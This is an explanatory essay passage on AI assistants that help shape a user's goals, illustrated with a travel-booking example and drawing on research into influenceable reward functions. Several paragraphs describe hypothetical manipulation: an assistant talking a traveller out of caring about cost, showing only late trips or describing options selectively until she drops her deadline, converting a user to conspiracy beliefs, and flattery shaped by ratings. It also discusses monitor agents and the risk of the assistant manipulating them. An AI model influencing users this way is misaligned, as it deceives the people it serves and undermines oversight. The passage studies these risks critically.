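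The assistant can test an answer by asking about the same preference in a different form. If the traveller's choices and her price for an hour both put r near 2, the assistant can treat that value as settled for now. If they disagree, averaging them would hide the disagreement. The assistant could instead tell her, "You chose B, but the price you gave for an hour favours A", and let her think about it. This takes more of her time, so it makes sense only when the two answers lead to different bookings.

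### Building the objective together

Dutta and colleagues make this kind of development part of their framework, HAI-Co², and call it *objective co-construction*. While the user and the system build a program or a plan, they also work out what would make it good. Dutta and colleagues explicitly allow the framework's utility function to reflect the AI's input as well as the user's feedback.

They contrast this with assistance games, a line of research in which the AI tries to learn an objective that the person already has. Their approach makes more sense for work whose requirements emerge along the way. A chess program doesn't need it, because everyone knows in advance what counts as winning. In one of their examples, an AI that has read many online reviews tells the user about a pattern of hotels refusing bookings, a risk she hadn't considered and now wants to avoid. Her objective has changed,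 but for a reason that she can check and would probably endorse.

The danger is that the system can now succeed by changing what she wants instead of finding a better trip. At r = 2, trip B has a utility of −21, and the eight-hour trip for €460 would be better, at −17.2. But if the assistant persuades her that money doesn't matter, r falls to 0 and the utility of B rises to −9, although the trip is the same. Utilities from two different sets of preferences aren't strictly comparable, but a system that learns from her satisfaction ratings would compare them anyway.

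*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem mathematically. The usual model scores every action with one fixed reward function, but in this paper the score also depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates the first one, which scores −100, but it turns him into a believer, and each one after that scores +100. A system that maximises his total score over three or more steps will therefore convert him, because the later gains outweigh the first loss, even though he would have objected at the start.

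Limiting how far ahead the system plans removes some of these incentives but not all. Flattery and clickbait are rewarded immediately, and a system that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for how they reduce trust later.

These small invented examples show what certain objectives reward, not how often real assistants manipulate people. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 suggests the concern is realistic, since OpenAI believes users' ratings helped make the model more flattering. Li and colleagues found no sign that GATE's questions had changed people's views, but they compared the average answers of different groups, so they would have missed shifts that cancel out. GPT-4 also had only five minutes with each person, and the researchers hadn't trained it to leave people satisfied.

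### Would the proposed safeguards work?

Dutta and colleagues recognise the risk and suggest several protections. One is a rule that the AI must clearly communicate any change to the objective. Developers could write examples of this behaviour and train the model on them. If the assistant then moves the deadline from 18:00 to 21:00 because that makes D available, it would tell the traveller, who could object to a change she might otherwise miss. A permanent list of her requirements, showing who proposed each change and why, would be better, because people skim messages.

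The rule doesn't cover cases where the assistant influences the user to make the change herself. The assistant could show her only late trips, or describe D enthusiastically and B dully, until she says that a late arrival is fine. It would then have nothing to announce, because she made the change. Zheng and colleagues' results also suggest that someone who has just had a helpful exchange may not read the announcement carefully.

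A second protection is a monitor, a separate AI agent that watches the first and alerts the user to changes the first didn't clearly communicate. Checking a record for unannounced changes is a well-defined task that a second system could do without any theory of manipulation. Dutta and colleagues also require that the first agent be unable to manipulate the monitor, but they don't explain how to achieve this.

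Judging whether a change was legitimate is much harder. Carroll and colleagues note that the same mathematical structure can describe both harmful and welcome influence, depending on the scenario it is used to model. A monitor that detects that the traveller has dropped her deadline can't determine from that alone whether the assistant wore her down or told her about a later start time. It would also need to check whether the assistant's reasons were true and whether it left out better trips.

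Dutta and colleagues also propose that the user's preferences should prevail when they conflict with the AI's. This rule seems right, and it settles open disagreements. If the assistant recommends A and the user wants B, it should book B. But the rule doesn't specify which of the user's views counts when they change. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some.

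They compare eight possible answers to this question and find flaws in all of them. Four are enough to show the difficulty.

| Whose view decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The user at the start | She can't change her mind, even for good reasons |
| The user at each moment | The system gains by making her easier to please |
| The user at the end | Her earlier objections to being influenced don't count |
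| Every view she could come to hold | The system may have to do nothing |

The rule in the last row is the most cautious. It allows the system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing according to each of those views. It would probably allow the system to tell the traveller truthfully that her appointment has moved, but it would forbid talking her into missing it, because the version of her that still wants to keep it would object. But almost any advice on a matter of taste could make some possible version of her unhappy, so an assistant that followed this rule strictly would rarely be much use.

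For a single trip, a less demanding rule may be enough. The assistant can follow her latest wish if she raised the change herself or if a mistake would be easy to undo. If the assistant suggested the change and the ticket is non-refundable, it should remind her what she originally asked for and wait for her to confirm. This rule wouldn't stop the assistant from slowly changing her preferences over months of bookings, because by then her original request might already reflect its influence.

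Dutta and colleagues argue that close cooperation itself protects a user, because she takes part in every step and can correct the course. This is an advantage over an agent that works alone and returns with a finished plan, but the assistant can also influence her at each step.
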